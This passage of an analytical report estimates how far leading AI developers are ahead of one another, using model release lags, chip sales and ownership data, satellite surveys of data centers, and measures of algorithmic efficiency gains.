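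Anthropic (2025) later gave Congress a shorter estimate. In written answers for a June 2025 hearing, it said that DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, had temporarily narrowed US developers' lead over Chinese developers from 18 months to 6. That figure does not contradict Amodei's, because it came from Anthropic's tests of national security capabilities and concerned a different model. The two estimates show how much a lead can vary with the model and the test, even when the same company makes both estimates.

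In this comparison, using training dates lengthens the lead by one to four months, while the error in a single "Confident" compute estimate corresponds to eight months. Correcting the dates in a compute database would therefore remove a bias that is small compared with the uncertainty in the compute estimates.

### Have release lags become shorter?

The correction would matter more if long lags like GPT-4's were still common. Buck and Anders attribute the shorter lags to competition and doubt that OpenAI can still hold back a leading model for seven months. The table lists models with some dated evidence that a working version existed before release. Most of the dates come from miclchen, who researched them with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and checked a sample by hand.

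| Model | Earliest dated evidence | Public release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amodei's training dates, January to April 2024 | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| GPT-4o | Snapshots for outside testers, early March 2024 | May 13, 2024 | 10 weeks |
| GPT-5 | Version for outside testers, July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 4 weeks |
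| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Version for outside testers, September 22, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Start of outside testing, November 13, 2025 | November 24, 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Version for outside testers, January 24, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Start of outside testing, April 2, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | 3 weeks |

The rows do not all measure the same interval, so the fall from seven months to a few weeks may be less dramatic than it looks. Only the figures for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet start from training. The others start when outsiders received a version of the model, which may have been long after the developer had a working one.

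OpenAI's models allow a somewhat fairer comparison. The company began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before release. The gap was ten weeks for GPT-4o, four weeks for GPT-5 and three for GPT-5.5. The shortening is what one would expect if Buck and Anders are right, but it could also have happened because OpenAI invited testers later.

A short testing period is weak evidence of a short release lag, as o1 shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received o1-preview on September 3, 2024, nine days before its release. By Buck and Anders's count, OpenAI had kept the project secret for almost ten months at that point. An analyst who knew only the testing dates would have estimated a lag of about nine days.

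Frequent releases are also weaker evidence of a short release lag than they seem. GPT-5.5 came out six weeks after GPT-5.4, a pace that *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) presents as a sign of fierce competition. But a company could release a model every six weeks and still hold each one for half a year if it worked on several at once. Frequent updates also make the end of training harder to define. If OpenAI made GPT-5.5 by continuing to train an earlier model, most of the compute could have been used long before the update.

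Finally, the table contains only released models, which can make the average lag look shorter than it is. If developers release half of their models after one month and half after twelve, the average lag is six and a half months. But six months after a group of models finishes training, an analyst will see only the first half and conclude that the average lag is one month. The same bias affects any list of recent releases, and it grows if companies start to hold back their most capable models. Mythos Preview is missing from the table because it has had no general release, so its lag has no end date.

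The evidence therefore supports a shorter lag for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sold in 2025 and early 2026, perhaps one or two months in most cases. If so, release lags would distort a comparison of two such models' benchmark scores or compute by no more than a couple of months.

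## Counting chips and watching data centers

A company can hide an unreleased model more easily than the chips used to train it or the building that houses them. Chip companies publish their revenue every quarter, and satellites photograph construction sites. A count of a developer's chips also includes the capacity used for training runs that outsiders don't know about. But it shows only whether the developer has the hardware to train a good model, not whether it has trained one.

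In September 2026, Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, completing a series of datasets that cover how many chips manufacturers have sold, which companies own them and which AI developers use them.

### From sales to working chips

Most of the sales estimates start from the revenue that chip companies report. The analysts convert chips into H100e using each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100e. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which has also disclosed its shipments directly. It is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, because the evidence is indirect. This uncertainty affects comparisons between developers, because Trainium probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, while OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips.

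A purchased chip may not be running yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, chip companies record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data center and be installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the whole delay at half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of one quarter. The evidence for this range is thin and comes largely from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, which reported an installation time of about three months and later cut it to weeks.

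Estimates of how much compute is running depend heavily on how long chips take to start work after they are sold. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that AI chips totaling about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were running at that point if chips take one quarter to start work, or 12 million if they take two.

Applying one typical delay to every chip can also mislead when some chips wait much longer than others. Suppose the stock of sold chips triples every year, a third of the chips start running at once, and the rest wait a year. Then 56% of the stock is running, but applying a one-year delay to every chip would give 33%.

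The delay cancels out in a comparison of two developers if it is the same for both, but in early 2025 it probably wasn't. Overheating racks held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months. This would have delayed a developer waiting for those chips but not one using TPUs or Trainium, and sales figures would not have shown the difference.

### Owning and renting

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who can train a model. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google and, since 2026, from SpaceX and CoreWeave. A ranking by ownership would credit Anthropic with almost no computing power and count part of what it uses toward Google, a competitor. Anthropic may come to own more, since its filing for a stock market listing included plans for its own data centers (Forlini,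 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Labs inside large companies have the opposite problem, because their parents own far more chips than the labs can use. Google owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total, but it rents many of these chips to other firms and uses others for search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of Google's chips, or 3.42 million H100e, were running at that point.

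To find the part that went to Google DeepMind, the analysts used a statement by Google's finance chief that the cloud business took about half of the company's machine-learning compute. That half includes business customers' use of Google's own Gemini models. They guessed that DeepMind's models and research accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

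Applying this to the running chips gives about 1.6 million H100e for DeepMind. The combined share could be between 32% and 67%, so guesses about Google's internal allocation alone make the estimate uncertain by a factor of two.

Meta is a similar case. It owned 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI used in total. But it also runs large models that choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram, and Epoch AI attributes only about half of the running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops its general AI models. SpaceXAI is the easiest to estimate, because it used nearly all the chips at its own sites and its parent, SpaceX, has published figures for them.

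### Converting OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI is the only one of the five large US developers that has disclosed its capacity over several years, which it reported in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. Its capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Converting these figures into H100e requires knowing the mix of chips and how much power each chip needs.

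A server with H100s needs about 1,275 watts per chip. Other computing equipment in the building raises this 14% to 1,453 watts, so one megawatt (MW) can power 688 H100s. A GB200 chip, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs 2,090 watts on the same basis but has the computing power of 2.53 H100s. A megawatt of GB200s therefore provides about 1,210 H100 equivalents (H100e).

OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that it kept its old ones and that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling at the time. By the end of 2025 this gives about three chips of the H100 generation for every two Blackwells. That mix implies that roughly two thirds of the 1,300 MW OpenAI added in 2025 went to Blackwell chips:

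1,300 × (2/3 × 1,210 + 1/3 × 688) ≈ 1.35 million H100e

Adding the 386,000 H100e from the end of 2024 gives 1.73 million. The full model, which also allows for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's figure, has a median of 1.74 million.

| End of year | Power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

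OpenAI's electric power tripled each year while its computing power roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt. A gap in chip stocks should therefore be converted into months using fourfold annual growth, and a gap in electric power using threefold annual growth.

OpenAI did not specify whether its gigawatts cover only the computing equipment or also the cooling and other systems in the building. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on computing equipment alone. If the other systems are included, the H100e figures would fall by up to about 30%.

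OpenAI's cloud bill provides a separate check. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, within 6% of the estimate from power. The two estimates differ more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 H100e from the bill and 384,000 from power (the same model's median, rounded slightly differently from the figure in the table). That difference equals about two and a half months of growth.

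### The five largest developers at the end of 2025

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 of all the compute each developer used for research, training and serving customers. The last two columns convert the figures into months, assuming fourfold growth a year, the rate for OpenAI's compute stock.

| Developer | H100e (median) | 90% interval | Months behind OpenAI | Width of the interval in months |
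|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | – | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 5 | 9 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 9 | 2 |

These errors are much smaller than those in estimates of training compute. Even the widest interval in the table spans only about eight months, compared with 16 months for a "Confident" estimate of one training run.

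The errors in these estimates are still too large to show who had the most compute. If the errors for OpenAI and DeepMind are unrelated and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the chance that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind is only about 60%. The chance that it had more than Anthropic is about 92%. Epoch AI is more certain than that, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

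Two companies' compute estimates can be easier to rank than their overlapping intervals suggest. If both companies use Nvidia chips, an error in the estimate of Nvidia's total sales moves both figures in the same direction and leaves their order unchanged. This helps less in comparing OpenAI with DeepMind, because DeepMind relies mainly on TPUs and its share of Google's chips is a guess.

The figures also depend on what counts as a developer's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that may have equaled up to a quarter of OpenAI's stock. Epoch AI leaves these out because OpenAI did not pay for them, but it includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell Anthropic's models because Anthropic pays for those. The choice could change either developer's total by 10 to 25%. The SpaceXAI figure is also slightly uncertain, because it is 635,000 H100e in the documentation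 but 615,000 in the launch announcement.

The list includes no Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) attributes this to its analysts' greater familiarity with the US industry.

### Two measures of Anthropic's compute

Power and spending data give different estimates of how far Anthropic trailed OpenAI in compute in 2025. OpenAI estimated in an investor memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of the year, a little over 70% of OpenAI's own 1.9 GW. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year, just over 40% of OpenAI's bill. If compute triples each year, OpenAI's lead is a little over three months by power and more than nine by spending.

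OpenAI promoted its compute advantage over Anthropic to investors, taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI therefore had a reason to make Anthropic look small, but its memo gave the larger of the two figures. Bias in the memo is unlikely to explain the gap.

Timing and price better explain the gap between the spending and power figures. A year's spending reflects the average stock of chips over the year, while the power figure describes the last day of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's stock grew from 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 560,000 over 2025, and Anthropic's $6.8 billion in spending comes to about $1.40 per H100e-hour. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about $2.10. The spending and power figures are consistent if Anthropic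 paid a third less than OpenAI for each unit of compute.

That is plausible, because much of Anthropic's chip stock was Trainium chips and TPUs, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. If Anthropic's growth came mostly late in the year, its average stock was smaller and it needed less of a discount.

Data centers are a third source of evidence. Project Rainier, a group of sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e at its Indiana campus by the end of 2025. Another Amazon site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, had about 200,000. Anthropic also rented a large number of Nvidia chips and TPUs. If it had only 42% of OpenAI's compute, its total would have been about 730,000 H100e, leaving only about 60,000 for everything outside the two Amazon sites, which supports the power figure.

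Anthropic's spending on compute has since grown faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It spent $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so if the fourth quarter matches the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to testimony by its president, Brockman. Anthropic's total would be 58% of that, up from 42% a year earlier.

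Growth in Anthropic's spending is a poor measure of growth in its compute, because some of the extra money pays for higher prices. The company books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded what it had booked, and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Google recently agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If these are Blackwells, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than three times what Anthropic seems to have paid in 2025.

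### Serving users, running experiments and training models

A developer uses its chips mainly to serve customers, run experiments and carry out final training runs. Two developers with equal stocks can therefore have very different amounts of compute left for research and training. Suppose each has a million H100e, but A needs 75% of its chips for customers and B needs 50%. B then has twice as much compute for research and training, which is a six-month lead if compute grows fourfold a year.

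OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research and development (R&D), which includes experiments and training. That left about 900,000 H100 equivalents for R&D at the end of the year. In 2024 it used more than half of its compute for R&D. Epoch AI estimated that most of that R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, a pattern it also sees at other labs.

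Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for users, according to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*. Applying R&D's 60% share of that spending to Anthropic's compute stock at the end of 2025 gives about 720,000 H100e for R&D, compared with OpenAI's 870,000 on the same basis. OpenAI led by a little over three months in total compute, but by less than two months in R&D compute.

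The split can also change quickly. Serving paying customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, according to listing documents described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Training, research and internal use of Claude took at least 66%. Internal use is hard to classify, since an engineer who writes code with Claude is using chips that neither serve a customer nor train a model. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that resource.

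Dollar shares may also differ from chip shares. If Anthropic trains on cheaper chips than it uses to serve customers, R&D's share of its computing power is larger than its share of the bill. H100e is also a better measure for training than for serving, because it leaves out a chip's memory and its links to other chips, which heavily affect serving speed. Epoch AI found that the capacity of AI chips to run agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year while their computing power grew 2.6-fold. A developer with newer chips may be able to serve the same number of users with a smaller share of its H100e and use the rest for research.

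Final training runs determine the training compute of the models that a developer can release now. Experiments can make later runs more efficient, so a developer might pull ahead by using more compute for experiments, without having the largest run. Serving customers brings in revenue to rent more chips. If a developer controls the chips that serve its customers, it can shift them to research, but it loses the revenue they bring in. It usually cannot shift chips on which a cloud company sells its models.

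For these reasons, the final training run can use a small part of a company's total compute. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GB200s, the run used about 250,000 H100e, which is 15% of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of what it had in 2026. OpenAI could have doubled or halved the size of the run without changing its total number of chips.

### Watching data centers

Company accounts appear after the fact and rarely include the chips' locations. Satellite images and local records show specific sites, often long before they open. Construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years at the sites in Epoch AI's database, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

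The analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and earlier research. They buy satellite images and look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Cooling is the most useful sign, because the equipment that removes the heat of tens of thousands of chips normally stands on the roof or beside the walls.

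Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers describes how the analysts turn these pictures into computing power. They count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from its type and the number and size of its fans, and calculate

power of the computing equipment = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The analysts then estimate the number of chips by dividing the power by what one chip and its share of the equipment need. If they don't know which chips are inside, they assume the types that the site's owner was buying about three months earlier.

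At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Their estimates are usually less exact, but about 80% of the time, an estimate of a site's power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The record for computing power at one site doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so an error of that size equals a little over three months of growth in the record. Errors can be larger if the analysts misidentify the equipment. They first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size.

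Permits can show what a company plans to build. Data centers generally need a permit for the air pollution from their diesel generators, and the application may list the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Plans can change, though, and Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. Company statements fill some of the remaining gaps. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

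Their database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute on December 3, 2026, with an interval of 30% to 79%. It cannot show that a developer lacks capacity, because the missing chips may be at a site the analysts haven't found. Experts also disagree about known sites. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, notes that Epoch AI expected Project Rainier in Indiana to be the first campus to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, ranked it fourth. Outsiders cannot easily settle such disputes, since SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

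### From a working site to a released model

Data center capacity is visible before a model comes out, so it could give early warning of a lead if the delay between a site starting to operate and a model's release were predictable. Two sites allow a rough test of whether it is.

xAI launched Colossus 1 in Memphis in August 2024, and the first 100,000 chips were fully operational in September. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, five to six months later. The model almost certainly came from this site. xAI's other computers amounted to about 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and would have needed almost three months at 40% utilization to reach 10^26 FLOP, the level that Grok 3 exceeded. The 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 could do it in a month.

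OpenAI's matching site is Abilene. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a satellite image from September 26, 2025 showed that the first two buildings were probably in full operation. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at its Stargate site in Texas. That site must be Abilene if Epoch AI was right in September 2026 that Abilene was the only Stargate campus in operation.

The buildings' power capacity is also consistent with 100,000 GB200s, which need about 209 MW for computing equipment. Adding the 40% that Epoch AI usually allows for cooling and other losses brings the total to 293 MW, and two buildings of 147 MW provide 294 MW. So OpenAI could have started a run of this size at Abilene in late September 2025, though probably not much earlier. It released Astra on September 3, 2026, a little over 11 months later.

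The delay was therefore about twice as long for Astra as for Grok 3. OpenAI delayed the release to strengthen safeguards, and it may also have used the chips for other work first, trained for longer or spent more time on post-training. If OpenAI also used the site for GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026, the delay before the site's first model was only seven months. With such a small sample and a spread of five or six months, the opening of a data center is too rough a guide to release dates to settle leads of three to six months.

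A training run that needed a whole data center could not have started before the site opened. This is true whenever the developer released the model, and even if it never released one. The table compares the sites by opening date.

| Site | Developer | Capacity | In operation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first phase | xAI | 100,000 H100e | September 2024 |
| Abilene, first two buildings | OpenAI | about 250,000 H100e | September 2025 |
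| Colossus 2, first phase | xAI | 278,000 H100e | October 2025 |
| Project Rainier, Indiana | Anthropic | 470,000 H100e | December 2025 |

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each had a site with at least 250,000 H100e by the end of 2025. The date for Anthropic's site, Project Rainier, is from when it had already reached 470,000 H100e, so it probably passed 250,000 earlier. On this measure, the three developers were at most about three months apart.

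### Changing tenants and idle capacity

A satellite image cannot show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists that site's user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Contracts between cloud companies and AI developers are often secret, and a data center's tenant can change without the building looking any different.

Colossus 1 is the clearest example. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the entire site (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. If the Colossus 1 lease had already applied at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have had about 1.47 million H100e and SpaceXAI about 340,000. The gap between them would have grown from six months to nearly 13, even though the chips would have stayed in place and SpaceX would still have owned them.

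SpaceX has also rented out chips to Google and to Reflection AI, a smaller developer. Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but about 1.1 million were available to SpaceXAI after Anthropic took over Colossus 1. Subtracting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 lowers that number further. Crediting SpaceXAI with both sites would overstate its compute by at least a quarter.

Even a developer that keeps its chips may not use them all in one training run. Late in 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said it would use to train frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, and Meta never released the model. Inferring the size of the run from the size of the cluster would have overestimated the number of chips by a factor of three, equal to about eight months of growth in training compute.

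## How algorithmic efficiency loosens the link between compute and capability

Knowing exactly how many FLOP went into a training run would not be enough to tell how good the model is. Grok 4 probably took several times the training compute of GPT-5 and still scored lower, perhaps because OpenAI had higher algorithmic efficiency. The term covers better training data as well as better algorithms. Data may account for most of the gains, according to Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

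### Effective compute

Researchers combine compute and efficiency in a single quantity:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is always relative to some older method. If a developer finds a way to reach with 10^25 FLOP a score that used to take 3 × 10^25, its efficiency is three and its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For two developers, A and B, with training compute C and efficiency e, the gap is

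effective compute ratio = (C_A ÷ C_B) × (e_A ÷ e_B)

Suppose somebody publishes a new method and both developers adopt it at the same time. Their efficiencies rise by the same factor, which cancels, so the compute ratio alone still gives the right answer. If only A knows the method, the two efficiencies no longer cancel.

Shared gains do change how many months a ratio is worth, because they speed up both developers. If training compute grows by a factor of g a year and efficiency by a factor of a, then

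years = ln(effective compute ratio) ÷ (ln g + ln a)

When compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A tenfold gap in compute then puts B 10 months behind A, instead of the 17 given by the rule for compute alone. B still needs 17 months before it can carry out a run as large as A's, but it can train a model as good as A's after 10 because by then it has better methods than A had. Errors in compute estimates also correspond to less time, so the factor of three allowed for a "Confident" estimate amounts to five months instead of eight.

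Private efficiency gains add another source of error. If A has ten times B's compute and the two are equally efficient, A's lead is 10 months. A secret method that doubles A's efficiency raises the effective ratio to 20 and the lead to 13 months. If B is instead three times as efficient as A, the lead shrinks to five months, and if B is ten times as efficient, it disappears. Outsiders can at best estimate the compute, so they would calculate a 10-month lead in all these cases.

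### How researchers measure efficiency gains

The most direct way to measure gains in algorithmic efficiency is to pick a level of capability, find successive models that reached it with less training compute, and calculate how fast the requirement fell. The alternative is to fit a statistical model that separates the effect of compute from the effect of time. Both methods require each model's training compute, benchmark results and release date.

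*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, or 22,000-fold in total. The estimate comes from a statistical model and covers only pre-training. A later calculation with updated data put the estimate's 95% interval at 1.5 to 64 times a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the work to newer models. They first placed 179 models on one capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks. The ECI uses the same approach with different units. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

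C = k ln F + b

Here k is the amount by which capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the developer's methods. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method, so they used three families that Meta had trained at several sizes: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, a model's score and compute determine its b. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

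e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, the estimate of how much capability rises with compute, because it is based on only 12 models. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives an efficiency gain of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50 times a year. When they estimated k from every model with a known training compute, the gain fell to 2.7-fold. But recent models are both larger and better designed than old ones, so this method probably counts some of the gains from better design as gains from compute.

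The same formula gives a rough estimate of the efficiency gap between OpenAI and xAI. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on this scale and Grok 4 scores 2.51. At a k of 0.168, the difference of 0.14 corresponds to 2.3 times as much effective compute for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues put Grok 4's training compute at around five times GPT-5's, so OpenAI would have been about 12 times as efficient as xAI. In Epoch AI's database, Grok 4's compute is seven to eight times GPT-5's, which would make OpenAI 16 to 18 times as efficient. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 12-fold efficiency gap equals 11 months of growth, in this case in favor of the developer with the smaller training run. Both compute estimates are speculative, so the true gap could be much smaller.

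Differences like this one also undermine the estimates of yearly progress. The 2024 model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. A researcher who worked on that model now calls the assumption clearly false in the Epoch AI essay. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that it could bias the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. The model also cannot show which developer is ahead, because it treats them all as equally efficient.

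### Testing one improvement at a time

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by training models with and without a particular improvement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed one component at a time, such as the method of normalizing the numbers inside the network, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. All the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

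That left most of the historical gain unexplained, so they tested whether some improvements save more compute in larger runs. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, a type of network common before 2017, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one.

In the paper's 2026 revision, the team extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, and found a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from switching to Transformers and better balancing model size against the amount of training data, both of which help more in larger training runs.

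The experiments used no more than 10^18 FLOP, about ten thousand times less than the level the team extrapolated to, according to Epoch AI's discussion of an earlier version of the paper. They also left out post-training, and the team took its figures for the effect of better data from other studies. The 2.1-fold figure is therefore probably too low for current models, which depend heavily on post-training and better data.

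If the result holds for large models, a developer that waits without adding compute can copy a published method but won't get the extra benefit that the method gives in a larger run. An efficiency rate measured while everybody's compute was growing would then overstate how fast such a developer catches up. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from new algorithms than small ones.

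The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the starting point. In the team's extrapolation, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, because the newer design is twice as efficient at every size. Developers competing today all have the Transformer, so rates measured from 2012 include gains that no longer give any of them an advantage.

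Large developers may also be the only ones able to find the next such method. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran small tests. Their report, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the biggest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. That would make the developer with the most chips more likely to have private algorithmic gains, so its compute advantage would understate its lead.

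### Catch-up efficiency

The highest estimates are of a different quantity, catch-up efficiency, which is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

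For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the post lists the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through these models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The median fall over all the scores was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was 57-fold, which the post rounds to 60.

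This rate and the sixfold rate of Ho and colleagues measure different things. Their main estimate covers the best models of each period and excludes distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger one. It approximates how much improved methods help a developer at the frontier. A developer that is catching up has advantages the frontier developer lacked. It knows the capability is possible, may have learned how others reached it, and can train on text generated by the leading model. The catch-up rate is therefore weak evidence of how fast a leader's own efficiency improves.

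The choice of starting models also affects the estimate. A commenter on the post objected that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency, which makes later progress look rapid. The author repeated the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim that these two models were responsible for the result.

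The objection holds at individual scores, where a difference between two companies can look like a trend over time. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that nobody improved algorithms that much in a week, but the trend line at that score still implies that the compute required falls 30,000-fold per year. GPT-5 and Grok 4 would imply an even faster fall. Ho and colleagues point out that a fivefold difference between models released a month apart implies a 5^12-fold change per year, or about 240 million-fold.

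Noise in the compute estimates pushes the rate up too. The method selects the model with the lowest estimated compute at each score, so a single estimate that is far too low can determine the trend line. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year before the author corrected a few faulty database entries.

Comparing two models from the same company avoids differences between developers. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after its Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. This fits the 60-fold annual rate, at which a tenfold reduction takes about seven months. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it uses more compute after training, which the comparison leaves out.

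The ranges for the estimates in the table are 95% intervals or the spread across methods and models, except for MIRI's forecast and Epoch AI's best guess, which have 80% intervals.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 statistical model, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, experiments | 2.1× | – |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
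| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI, catch-up from 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | – |
| MIRI, forecast for the following year | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, best guess including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Epoch AI's essay gives a reason to be cautious even about the guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not that different. Better data and methods that work best at large scale could explain part of the discrepancy, but the author is not sure that they explain all of it.

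### How long a follower needs

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that the leader used for its best model. The follower can match that model once its methods have become ten times as efficient, or sooner if its compute also grows. The table gives the wait in months for both cases.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Follower's compute stays the same | Follower's compute grows fivefold a year |
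|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 | 10 |
| 6× | 15 | 8 |
| 16× | 10 | 6 |
| 60× | 7 | 5 |

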